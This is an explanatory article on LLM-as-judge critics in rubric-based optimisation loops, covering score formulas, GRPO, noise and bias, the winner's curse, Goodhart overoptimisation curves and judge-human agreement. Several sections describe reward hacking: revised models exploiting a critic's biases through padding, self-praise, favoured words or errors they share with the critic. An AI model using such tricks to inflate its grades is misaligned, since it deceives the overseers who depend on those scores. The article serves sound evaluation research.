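# Using a stronger language model as an automated critic: rubric scores, drift and reward hacking in optimisation loops

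## How a critic, a rubric and a revised model form a loop

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can both write text and grade it. Developers use one model to grade another's answers when no simple test can show whether an answer is good. A computer can compare a sum with the known result or run a program against its tests, but it has no comparable check for medical advice, a research summary or a reply to an annoyed customer. People can grade such texts, but this costs money and takes too long for a developer who wants to try hundreds of variants.

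The critic is the model that does the grading; papers also call it the judge, verifier or grader. It works from a rubric, a written list of criteria that usually carry weights. The revised model is the one whose work the grades are meant to improve. It generates an answer, the critic grades the answer against the rubric and returns feedback, and the feedback affects what the revised model does next. This forms a loop, which repeats until the score reaches a target or the budget runs out.

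### A loop with a target of 0.95

Azov, Pelc and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Customer Review Response Generation Based on LLMs*, built such a loop at Intel to answer reviews of an app. They collected 49 real reviews, each with a reply by a human expert, and set 21 aside for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a reply to every review from a one-sentence prompt. GPT-4 also acted as the critic, rating each reply from 1 to 5 on relevance, specificity to the app, accuracy and grammar, and suggesting improvements. To judge accuracy, it could compare the reply with the expert's. The system rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them, counting accuracy double. GPT-4 then rewrote the prompt using the suggestions for the worst-scoring 30% of replies, plus a random 10% so that the prompt would not fit only the hard cases. The loop ended when the critic's score reached 0.95, when the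 score stopped rising, or after a maximum number of rounds.

In one example, a user's review complained that the app was missing from Android stores and from the company's official website. The first reply scored 0.79, and the critic's comments listed two faults, the lack of direct links and the lack of any response to the point about the website. The rewritten prompt was a long paragraph that included an instruction to link to the Lenovo, Tencent and Baidu stores. The next reply said that the links were on the official website, where the user had already looked. It scored 0.89, a rise of 0.10, although the critic's comments still listed the missing links and the unanswered complaint.

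Across all the reviews, though, the critic's average rose from 0.81 to 0.91 on the reviews used for tuning and from 0.87 to 0.90 on the test reviews. Since it did not reach 0.95, the loop presumably ended under one of its other stopping rules. Four colleagues from outside the project then graded the test replies without knowing which prompt had produced them, and their average rose from 0.78 to 0.85. That gain of 0.07 is larger than the critic's 0.03 on the test reviews, but 21 reviews is a small sample and the human average did not count accuracy double.

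### Three things a loop can revise

The Intel loop revised GPT-4's prompt, the standing instructions that come before each task, without changing the model itself. Any strength or flaw in the new prompt carries over to every later review.

Other loops revise a single answer. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents one that developers can switch on in the company's agent service. The user writes a rubric with criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values". A grader reports which criteria passed and which failed, and the agent tries again until the grader passes the work or the rounds run out (three by default, twenty at most). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that the grader has its own context window, the text a model works from, so that the agent's reasoning does not influence the grade. LangChain, which makes software for building agents,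 offers a similar tool, but its grader reads the transcript of the agent's work. It stops when every criterion passes, which amounts to a target score of 1.

The third kind of loop revises the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. (These are different from the weights given to criteria in a rubric.) Training runs over thousands of prompts, and each round of grading adjusts the model's weights slightly. There is usually no target score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained for five passes through their prompts.

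A critic's mistake does more damage when the loop revises a prompt rather than a single answer, and more still when it updates the model's weights. In the answer loop the mistake spoils one document, while in the prompt loop it can end up as an instruction in the prompt. In training it becomes part of the model's behaviour, and the developer may have no record of the cause.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model at Anthropic criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, each time against a principle drawn at random from a short written list, and then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second phase, a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle, and many such choices were used to train a scoring model that supplied the reward for further training. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used no training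 and had one model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it for at most four rounds. A few months later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of what it called "LLM-as-a-judge". Rubrics became training rewards in their own right in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, with a reference answer to draw on, and trained a smaller model on the resulting scores. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat a constitution as the general case, a set of criteria fixed before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric as its adaptation to one prompt or field.

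### From verdicts to a score

A critic that works through a rubric normally marks each criterion as met or not met. Some criteria describe things the answer should contain and have positive weights. Others describe faults and have negative weights. Mahmoud and colleagues combine the verdicts like this:

score = (weights of the positive criteria met + absolute weights of the faults avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

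Suppose the question is how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has four criteria with weights 5, 3, 2 and −4. The absolute values of the weights add up to 14.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water | 5 | met, 5 | met, 5 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | met, 3 | met, 3 |
| Advises covering it with a clean dressing | 2 | not met, 0 | not met, 0 |
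| Recommends putting butter on it | −4 | avoided, 4 | committed, 0 |
| Score | | 12/14 = 0.86 | 8/14 = 0.57 |

On this rubric, an empty answer scores 4/14, or 0.29, because it earns the 4 points for not recommending butter. A target of 0.95 requires a perfect score, since an answer that lacks only the least important item scores 0.86. With forty small criteria, the same target would allow a couple of failures.

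A score such as 0.80 is hard to interpret without its formula, because other conventions would score the same answers differently. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts points for faults and divides the result by the positive points alone. Under that formula, Answer A would score 0.80, Answer B 0.40 and the empty answer 0. Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults as things to avoid, so avoiding them earns credit like meeting any other criterion. They also tried giving the critic the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the critic to decide how to weigh the criteria.

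### One answer at a time, or two

The grading described so far is pointwise, meaning the critic assesses one answer by itself. In pairwise grading, the critic receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. A developer can compare two pointwise scores to get a pairwise result. But a pairwise result can't be converted into pointwise verdicts, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because a developer who knows only that answer A beat answer B doesn't know which criteria either one met.

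Zheng and colleagues warned that pointwise scores can miss subtle differences between answers, and *EvoRS* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as often steadier in such cases. But the verdict can depend on which answer comes first, and pairwise grading takes more compute because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests, among other methods, picking one answer at random and comparing the rest with it, which reduces the 120 comparisons to 15.

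Pointwise and pairwise grading can both produce scores that fail to separate better reports from worse ones. In *QUEST* (2026), a project to train agents that write research reports, the developers began with pointwise grading and found that about half of all scores were near 1. They suspected that a critic tends to give high marks when it has nothing to compare a report against. They then had the critic compare each report with one by a stronger teacher model, but the agent in training lost nearly every time, so almost all its scores were 0. The developers eventually redesigned the pairwise scoring.

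### How training uses the score

A developer needs a rule for turning scores into changes to a model's weights. Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project to improve a model's mathematics. The revised model, called the "policy", writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in Gunjal and colleagues' work), and the critic scores them all. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. It then makes answers that scored above the average slightly more probable and those below it slightly less. To prevent large, sudden changes, a further term keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

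Four answers to the burn question might score 12/14, 8/14, 8/14 and 4/14, an average of 8/14. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first answer +1.41, the last −1.41 and the middle two 0, so the middle two have no influence on the update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only an answer's standing within its group counts in GRPO, whereas older methods try to estimate the value of every answer accurately.

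The effect of a critic's leniency depends on the loop. If the critic adds 0.1 to every answer in the group, GRPO makes exactly the same update as before, because subtracting the group average removes the extra 0.1. In a loop with a target score, the same leniency ends revision too early. Leniency distorts GRPO's update when it favours only some answers, such as long ones, because those then rise above the average for the wrong reason. If the critic gives every answer in the group the same score, as can easily happen with inflated scores like those in *QUEST*, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

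### What makes a critic stronger

A "stronger" critic usually means a model that does better on tests in general. That helps a good deal, but it is not the same as being good at grading. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked directly but misjudged after reading the wrong answers it was given to grade. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges on descriptions of play in a landing game. The stronger judge, Flash, was better than Flash-Lite at ranking the descriptions (by 1.4 percentage points) but worse at scoring them one by one (by 1.8). Flash's individual scores bunched at the extremes, with 731 descriptions at 9 and 274 at 0, so half of the possible comparisons between them were ties.

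Another option is to train a model specifically to grade, but the results are uneven. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, this training brought a 10-point improvement with a 32-billion-parameter critic and none with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic.

A critic can also judge better when it reasons first or has extra information or tools. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when it reasoned step by step first, and to 3 when it had a reference solution. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a similar effect outside mathematics. Reference answers raised the average accuracy of eleven open models at pointwise grading from 67.8% to 73.6%, nearly half the distance to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which averaged 80.0% without them.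 Tools can also help. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, show a grader that opens every web address in a research brief and checks every quotation before it passes the brief. The Intel loop is similar, because the writer and critic were the same model and the critic's advantage was having the expert's reply.

The critic in a loop can be stronger than the model it grades, but it is often not the best one its developers could get, because using the best one to grade every answer would be expensive. One pass through 20,000 prompts with 16 answers each takes 320,000 gradings. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini for the routine grading and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they said costs 20 times as much, only for a check every 20 training steps. Saving money this way reduces accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate critics with a panel of three leading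 models and found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

### The score and the thing it stands for

The critic's score inside the loop is a proxy score, a stand-in for real quality, which the loop does not measure directly. To find out how well the score tracks quality, researchers use a reference judge, which is a person, model or panel whose grades serve only as a check and do not feed back into the loop. The four Intel colleagues filled this role, as did the three-model panel of Mahmoud and colleagues, who describe their panel as a stronger reference but expressly not as the truth. A reference judge can also be wrong, and one built from language models may miss some of the same problems as the critic.

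Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in ways that leave real quality unchanged or lower. It doesn't require intent, because a loop that keeps whatever scores well will keep a trick as readily as an improvement. On the burn rubric, Answer A could mention dressings in passing without advising the reader to use one. A careless critic would give false credit for the third criterion, raising the score from 0.86 to 1. The answer could also genuinely meet all four criteria but add confident errors that no criterion covers. A better critic would catch the false credit. The added errors get through because of a gap in the rubric, so even a critic that applies it faithfully will not penalise them.

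Drift is a change over time in what a score means. It can happen when a provider replaces the model behind the critic, which Zheng and colleagues expected to shift absolute scores more than pairwise verdicts. It can also happen when someone rewords the rubric, when the rubric's writers change what they want from an answer, or when the answers no longer resemble those used to check the critic. The *DeepSeekMath* team suspected that, as the model they were training changed, an old scoring model might no longer be adequate to supervise it. In some runs they therefore kept retraining the scoring model on fresh answers mixed with 10% of the earlier data.

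## What theory predicts when a judge's score is maximised

Every grade from a critic is a sum of three parts:

score = real quality + systematic bias + random noise

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a critic's score as the sum of the answer's quality, the critic's bias and noise. Noise is the part that changes when the critic grades the same answer again. Bias is the difference between the critic's average grade over many gradings and the grade the answer deserves. For example, a critic that favours confident wording consistently overrates confident answers. An optimisation loop responds only to the total score, so a point from noise or bias counts as much as a point from quality.

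### Lucky attempts at a target

Suppose an answer deserves 7.0 out of 10. The critic has no bias, its noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the loop stops at a score of 8.0. That target is two standard deviations above what the answer deserves, so a single grading passes it 2.3% of the time. If the loop keeps rewriting the answer without making it better or worse, each rewrite gets a fresh grade and another 2.3% chance of passing. The probability of at least one pass is 21% after ten attempts and 50% after thirty. When one passes, the loop records a score of 8.0 or more for an answer that still deserves 7.0.

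Grading the winning answer again would usually expose this, because the new grade would on average be 7.0. Averaging several grades before comparing with the target also helps. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of grades, so averaging four grades halves it from 0.5 to 0.25. The target is then four standard deviations away, and thirty attempts produce at least one pass only about 0.1% of the time.

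Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this noise by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini grade the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. When the models compared two answers, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on each pair went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 comparisons to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so the verdicts might be steadier in a more mixed set.

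### Keeping the best of several answers

Some loops have no target. They generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Suppose that quality and noise vary independently from answer to answer, both with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner an expected score of 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. Its expected quality follows from a standard formula:

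expected quality = score × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + noise variance)

With equal variances, the winner's expected quality is half its expected score, or 1.09, and the other half is noise in the grading. A critic without noise would pick an answer with an expected quality of 1.54. Averaging four grades per answer recovers much of the difference by cutting the noise variance to a quarter. The winner then has an expected score of 1.72 and an expected quality of 1.38.

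Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The gain of 1.09 is still a real improvement in quality. Under these assumptions, picking from more answers always raises expected quality, but by less than the score suggests.

The variances in the formula are among answers to the same prompt, and a critic's overall agreement with a reference judge can be misleading about them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, yet picking the answer it scored highest captured only 21% of the possible gain from perfect picking. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall, which doesn't help in choosing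 between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and two-thirds of the pairs were ties. In the idealised example above, the share of the possible gain captured equals the within-prompt correlation (1.09 ÷ 1.54 = 0.71), so a correlation of 0.27 with many ties fits the 21% result quite well.

A loop that revises a prompt repeats this selection every round. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) analyses loops that keep a rewritten prompt whenever it scores better on a small set of test questions. The noise comes from the small number of questions, but the mathematics is the same. Suppose that every rewrite lowers true accuracy by 1 point, but in 30% of rounds the rewrite scores better by chance and is kept. True accuracy then falls by an average of 0.3 points per round, even though every accepted rewrite appears to be an improvement.

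This prediction assumes fresh test questions in each round. Most systems reuse the same questions, so a prompt accepted by luck keeps its inflated score, and later rewrites have to beat that score. This may block some bad rewrites and some good ones. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a steady decline appeared in early runs but not in the larger, preregistered study. The inflation persisted. With 16 reused questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unseen questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher.

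### Why averaging leaves bias in place

Averaging repeated gradings of an answer reduces noise but not bias, because the bias is the same in every grading. If the answer that deserves 7.0 gains a trick that the critic overrates by 1.2 points, its average grade rises to 8.2. A single grading then wrongly passes it 66% of the time, and an average of 25 gradings does so 98% of the time.

Averaging over different critics can reduce bias only where the critics differ. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variance of an evaluation into several terms and shows that more test cases or more generated answers shrink the noise, while the bias term depends only on the number of critics. The bias term vanishes when every critic on the panel grades equally often. However, the formula measures each critic's bias from the panel's own average, so the average bias is zero by definition, and a bias that all the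 critics share, such as overrating long answers, is left out.

### When a loop climbs the bias

As with leniency in GRPO, a judge's bias can steer training only if it affects some answers' scores more than others. In a small training step, the average of each part of the score, quality and bias, rises in proportion to its covariance with the total. If the two parts are independent, the gain therefore divides between them in proportion to their variances. Early in training, answers may differ a lot in quality and little in bias, so most of the gain comes from quality. Once the model being trained has fixed what it can, the remaining differences in score may come mostly from bias. Quality starts to fall if the two conflict, for example when padding that raises the score crowds out useful advice.

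A bias is also easier to exploit if the revised model can do so through a general habit. A reassuring closing sentence fits answers about both burns and broken wrists, while correct advice on burns doesn't help with a broken wrist. The revised model can also add the sentence on every attempt, even if it lacks the knowledge to give a better diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues tested these ideas by giving a critic a known bias and training a small model against it. They found that the model discovered a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to occur in good answers anyway. In an instruction-following task, the model began exploiting a preference for certain words around step 116, but took until about step 478 to exploit a preference for self-praise, which early in training was more common in poor answers. Some features were also harder for the model to produce. When asked directly, it used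 the favoured words every time but produced a required format only 66% of the time, and the format trick spread more slowly once discovered. The comparison rests on only a few runs, but it agrees with the idea that a loop favours whatever raises the score most easily.

### Errors that critic and revised model share

So far the critic's errors have been independent of the revised model's. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a serious error and the critic misses one error in ten. If the misses are spread evenly, 2% of all answers contain an undetected error. But if the critic shares the model's misconception in half of the wrong answers and misses all of those errors, the figure rises to 11%. Revision then makes the score more misleading, because the loop corrects the errors the critic reports and leaves the shared ones in answers that score highly.

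*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a critic and writer built on the same model can drift towards a "shared adversarial example", a text that both wrongly judge to be good. A critic built on a different model should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more of the same mistakes when they share a developer or architecture, and that accurate models also do. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that combining model families lowered the correlation between the models' errors but did not reduce their shared blind spot.

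### Goodhart's law and the curves of 2022

The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) described this effect with curves that can be fitted to data. They worked at OpenAI with GPT-3-generation models, before rubrics became training rewards. Their critics were reward models, which learn to give each answer a single score by training on many comparisons that show which of two answers was preferred.

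"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference judge because human grades would have cost too much. The judge labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. The study then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the reference judge's score. That score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

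One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small critic scored the correct one, "A sponge", highest at 0.23, and the reference judge gave it 0.48. Out of a hundred, the critic's top answer was about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the reference judge scored −0.34. Out of 30,000, the critic's top answer was about a pothole. The reference judge gave that answer 0.55, more than it had given the sponge, so it was not reliable on this riddle either.

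To compare runs, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log (probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

The average runs over answers that the new model produces, and the logarithm is the natural one. If the model has not changed, KL is 0. If every answer it gives is twice as probable as before, KL is log 2, or 0.69. With d standing for the square root of KL, and the starting model's quality set to 0, these curves fitted the reference scores:

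best-of-n: quality = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(a − b·log d)

In best-of-n, a describes how quickly quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both must be fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, where quality is a²/4b, and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

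Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged, but picking the top answer shifts the distribution of outputs, and this shift can also be measured as a KL divergence. Gao and colleagues calculated it as log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula is an upper bound on the true KL. If a model has only two possible answers, each with a probability of one half, the true KL cannot exceed 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n answers are unlikely to include duplicates, as is normal with long texts.

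The table shows the best-of-n curve for invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit, and the decline after the peak is slow because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n to make the same progress, so the same d does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

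They linked the coefficients to different kinds of Goodhart effect. Selecting for noise reduces a, but independent normal noise cannot make quality fall, so something else must explain b. They thought the main cause was that optimised answers no longer resembled those the critic had learned from. For example, a critic may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length when it has stopped being useful. In a further kind of Goodhart effect, the revised model deliberately manipulates the critic. Models of the time could not do this, and the researchers warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

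### Later theory

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fits about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the curve's rise and fall.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turning point geometrically. A walker wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east. This takes the walker further north until a slanting fence blocks the way. The walker can still make progress in the compass's direction by following the fence, even if that now means moving south. The fence represents the limits on what the model can do.

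Quality does not have to fall, though. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive four possible patterns for best-of-n and similar methods: quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. These are best read as the simple cases, because average quality can change direction more than once if quality goes up and down several times as the critic's score increases.

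How often the judge makes large errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, a model can reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no gain in quality, even under a KL penalty. If large errors are rare and unrelated to quality, optimisation under the same penalty still improves quality. A rubric score between 0 and 1 limits the size of errors, which rules out the first case. Errors can still be related to quality, though, and *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors among the very best answers do the most damage.

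Two results concern where the peak lies. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n can fall short of a near-ideal choice. Leaving out constants, the bound is

1/N + ε√N

where N is the number of answers and ε the critic's typical error on the starting model's answers. The first term shrinks because a larger set is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because it is also more likely to contain one that the critic badly overrates. Halving the critic's error raises the best N by a factor of only about 1.6. The researchers also construct cases in which the loss really does grow with √N.

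Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of data used to train the critic. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and KL may rise to K, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M. Going beyond K ≈ log M therefore brings a risk of over-optimisation and no further gain. Doubling that limit from 6.9 to 13.8 takes a million comparisons instead of a thousand. Their formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reference model well. A general-purpose model with a rubric has no comparable M, so a developer can't use the formula to find a safe K for it.

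The loops described earlier also do not all follow the same curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares work on training weights, selecting answers and revising prompts, and concludes that the evidence supports shared mechanisms but not a universal law.

### The case for a stronger critic

If the critic's errors cause the trouble, a better critic should help. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficient b fell smoothly as their reward models grew, so the true score peaks later and higher. A model may also grade better than it writes, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. For example, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, and people often recognise a name they could not recall.

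*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that learning to verify does not require learning to generate, and demonstrates this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Models with a billion parameters, trained as graders, accurately told correct routes from incorrect ones, although the language models behind some of them could not produce a single correct route. If this held for every task, even a critic no stronger than the revised model could guide it to answers that neither would normally write.

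But the advantage of checking answers over generating them depends on the model and the task. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models gain from filtering their own answers. Small models gained nothing or got worse with almost every method of checking, and with some methods the gain grew with the computing power used in training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work that found no such advantage on a set of factual questions, and other work in which models generated better than they verified. Recognising a correct route takes a few mechanical steps, but a critic that reads an unfamiliar claim about a drug has to know the fact or look it up, much as the writer did.

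A stronger judge also can't make up for missing evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which a judge flagged a faulty answer only after it received the three passages the answer should have been based on. The paper concludes that how a judge is connected to the task matters more than which judge is used.

A stronger critic may also share more errors with the revised model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities grow. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of rubric judge and finds that their errors remained correlated with each other when each vendor's more expensive model was used. The data could not show whether the correlation came from shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

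A critic's high average accuracy gives limited protection when a loop searches for high-scoring answers. A critic that wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, independently each time, has a 63% chance of passing at least one of a hundred bad answers. A stronger critic might lower the rate to 0.1%, but a loop can make more attempts, and training can make the wrongly passed answers common.

### What only measurement can settle

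The size of a given critic's bias and the point where true quality peaks cannot be determined from theory or from the critic's own scores. Grading the same output repeatedly measures the noise, but each score still adds quality and bias together. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 could therefore come from better quality or more bias. Separating the two requires a reference judge whose errors differ from the critic's.

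The reference judge has to grade answers from several points along the loop, not just at the start, because the starting model may rarely produce the features that the critic overrates. Some of those points must lie beyond the peak in quality to locate it. A developer who stops while quality is still rising learns only that the peak is further on. Huang and colleagues caution that in practice it may be impossible to know where over-optimisation begins, especially for an individual prompt.

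## Studies of how well model judges agree with people

Most studies of model judges use a fixed set of answers, outside any optimisation loop. People and a model grade the same answers, and researchers count how often the grades match. This costs much less than running a loop and paying people to grade its output at every stage, so developers often choose a critic based on such studies.

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which people compared pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench, a test for chatbots. GPT-4's choice matched theirs more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. The figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie. It also measures overall preference in general chat, so it doesn't show whether a model can check a medical answer against twenty criteria.

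### Raw agreement, kappa and macro-F1

Raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which the judge and the person match, can make a judge that never finds fault look good. The table uses an example in which a physician marks 80 of 100 criteria as met, and compares a judge that marks everything as met with one that errs in both directions.

| | Judge A: always "met" | Judge B: errs both ways |
|---|---|---|
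| Both mark as met | 80 | 70 |
| Only the physician marks as met | 0 | 10 |
| Only the judge marks as met | 20 | 10 |
| Both mark as not met | 0 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.38 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they gave verdicts at random but in the same proportions. Judge B and the physician each mark 80% of criteria as met, so they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Judge A would agree with the physician by chance on 80%, which equals its observed agreement. Weighted kappa counts nearby ratings on a scale as partial agreement, and Fleiss's kappa allows more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected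 disagreement, can do both.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The F1 for "not met" is twice the number of criteria that both raters marked as not met, divided by the total number of "not met" verdicts from the two raters. For Judge B that is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.50. The F1 for "met", calculated the same way, is 140 ÷ 160 = 0.88.

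Some real judges are almost as lenient as Judge A. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a test at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. The judges recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught under 25% of the incorrect feedback. If 90% of the feedback were correct, a judge with those rates would still reach 89% raw agreement.

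### Preferences and correct answers

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) repeated the MT-Bench comparison with 21 models released between April 2024 and March 2026. Raw agreement with the human choices ranged from 79% to 85%, almost the same as in 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.51.

The paper gives a kappa of about 0.48 for a judge with 85% raw agreement. Chance can explain only part of this gap, although the paper attributes the gap to chance. With three equally common verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie), chance agreement is one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out and the kappa seems to include. A kappa of 0.48 would then correspond to 65% agreement across all comparisons. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* reports similar results, with the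 best of many combinations of judge and prompting method reaching 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549. It seems that judges match people well when people have a clear preference, but often disagree with them about whether one answer is better at all.

Newer models agree with people on MT-Bench little better than older ones. Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.45 for GPT-4o (2024) and 0.46 for GPT-5.4 (2026). On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labelled with the objectively correct answer, the same two models reached 0.31 and 0.61, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a critic chosen for its match with people's preferences may be poor at spotting errors. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which might have scored higher with it on.

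### How far people agree with each other

One likely reason for the lack of progress on MT-Bench is that people's preferences differ, which limits how closely any judge can match them. Suppose every question has a right verdict and each person gives it 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree 68% of the time. In a study with one rater per answer, even a judge that is always right would agree with the raters only about 80% of the time.

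Many studies therefore take a majority vote of several people's verdicts, which removes some individual mistakes but can make the judge look better than it is. In the same example, the majority of three people is right 90% of the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time agrees with it in 74% of cases. Two people agree with each other in only 68% of cases, although each is as accurate as the judge. A fair baseline is how often a fourth person agrees with the same majority, which would also be 74%.

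*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared judges of code summaries and commit messages with a matched human baseline. It found that pooled labels often make judges appear to equal or surpass people when the human raters disagree. This effect may partly explain a result in *FinTrace* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks. The judge's ratings of final answer quality had a weighted kappa of 0.720 with the human consensus, compared with 0.567 between people. The comparison covered only 30 answers.

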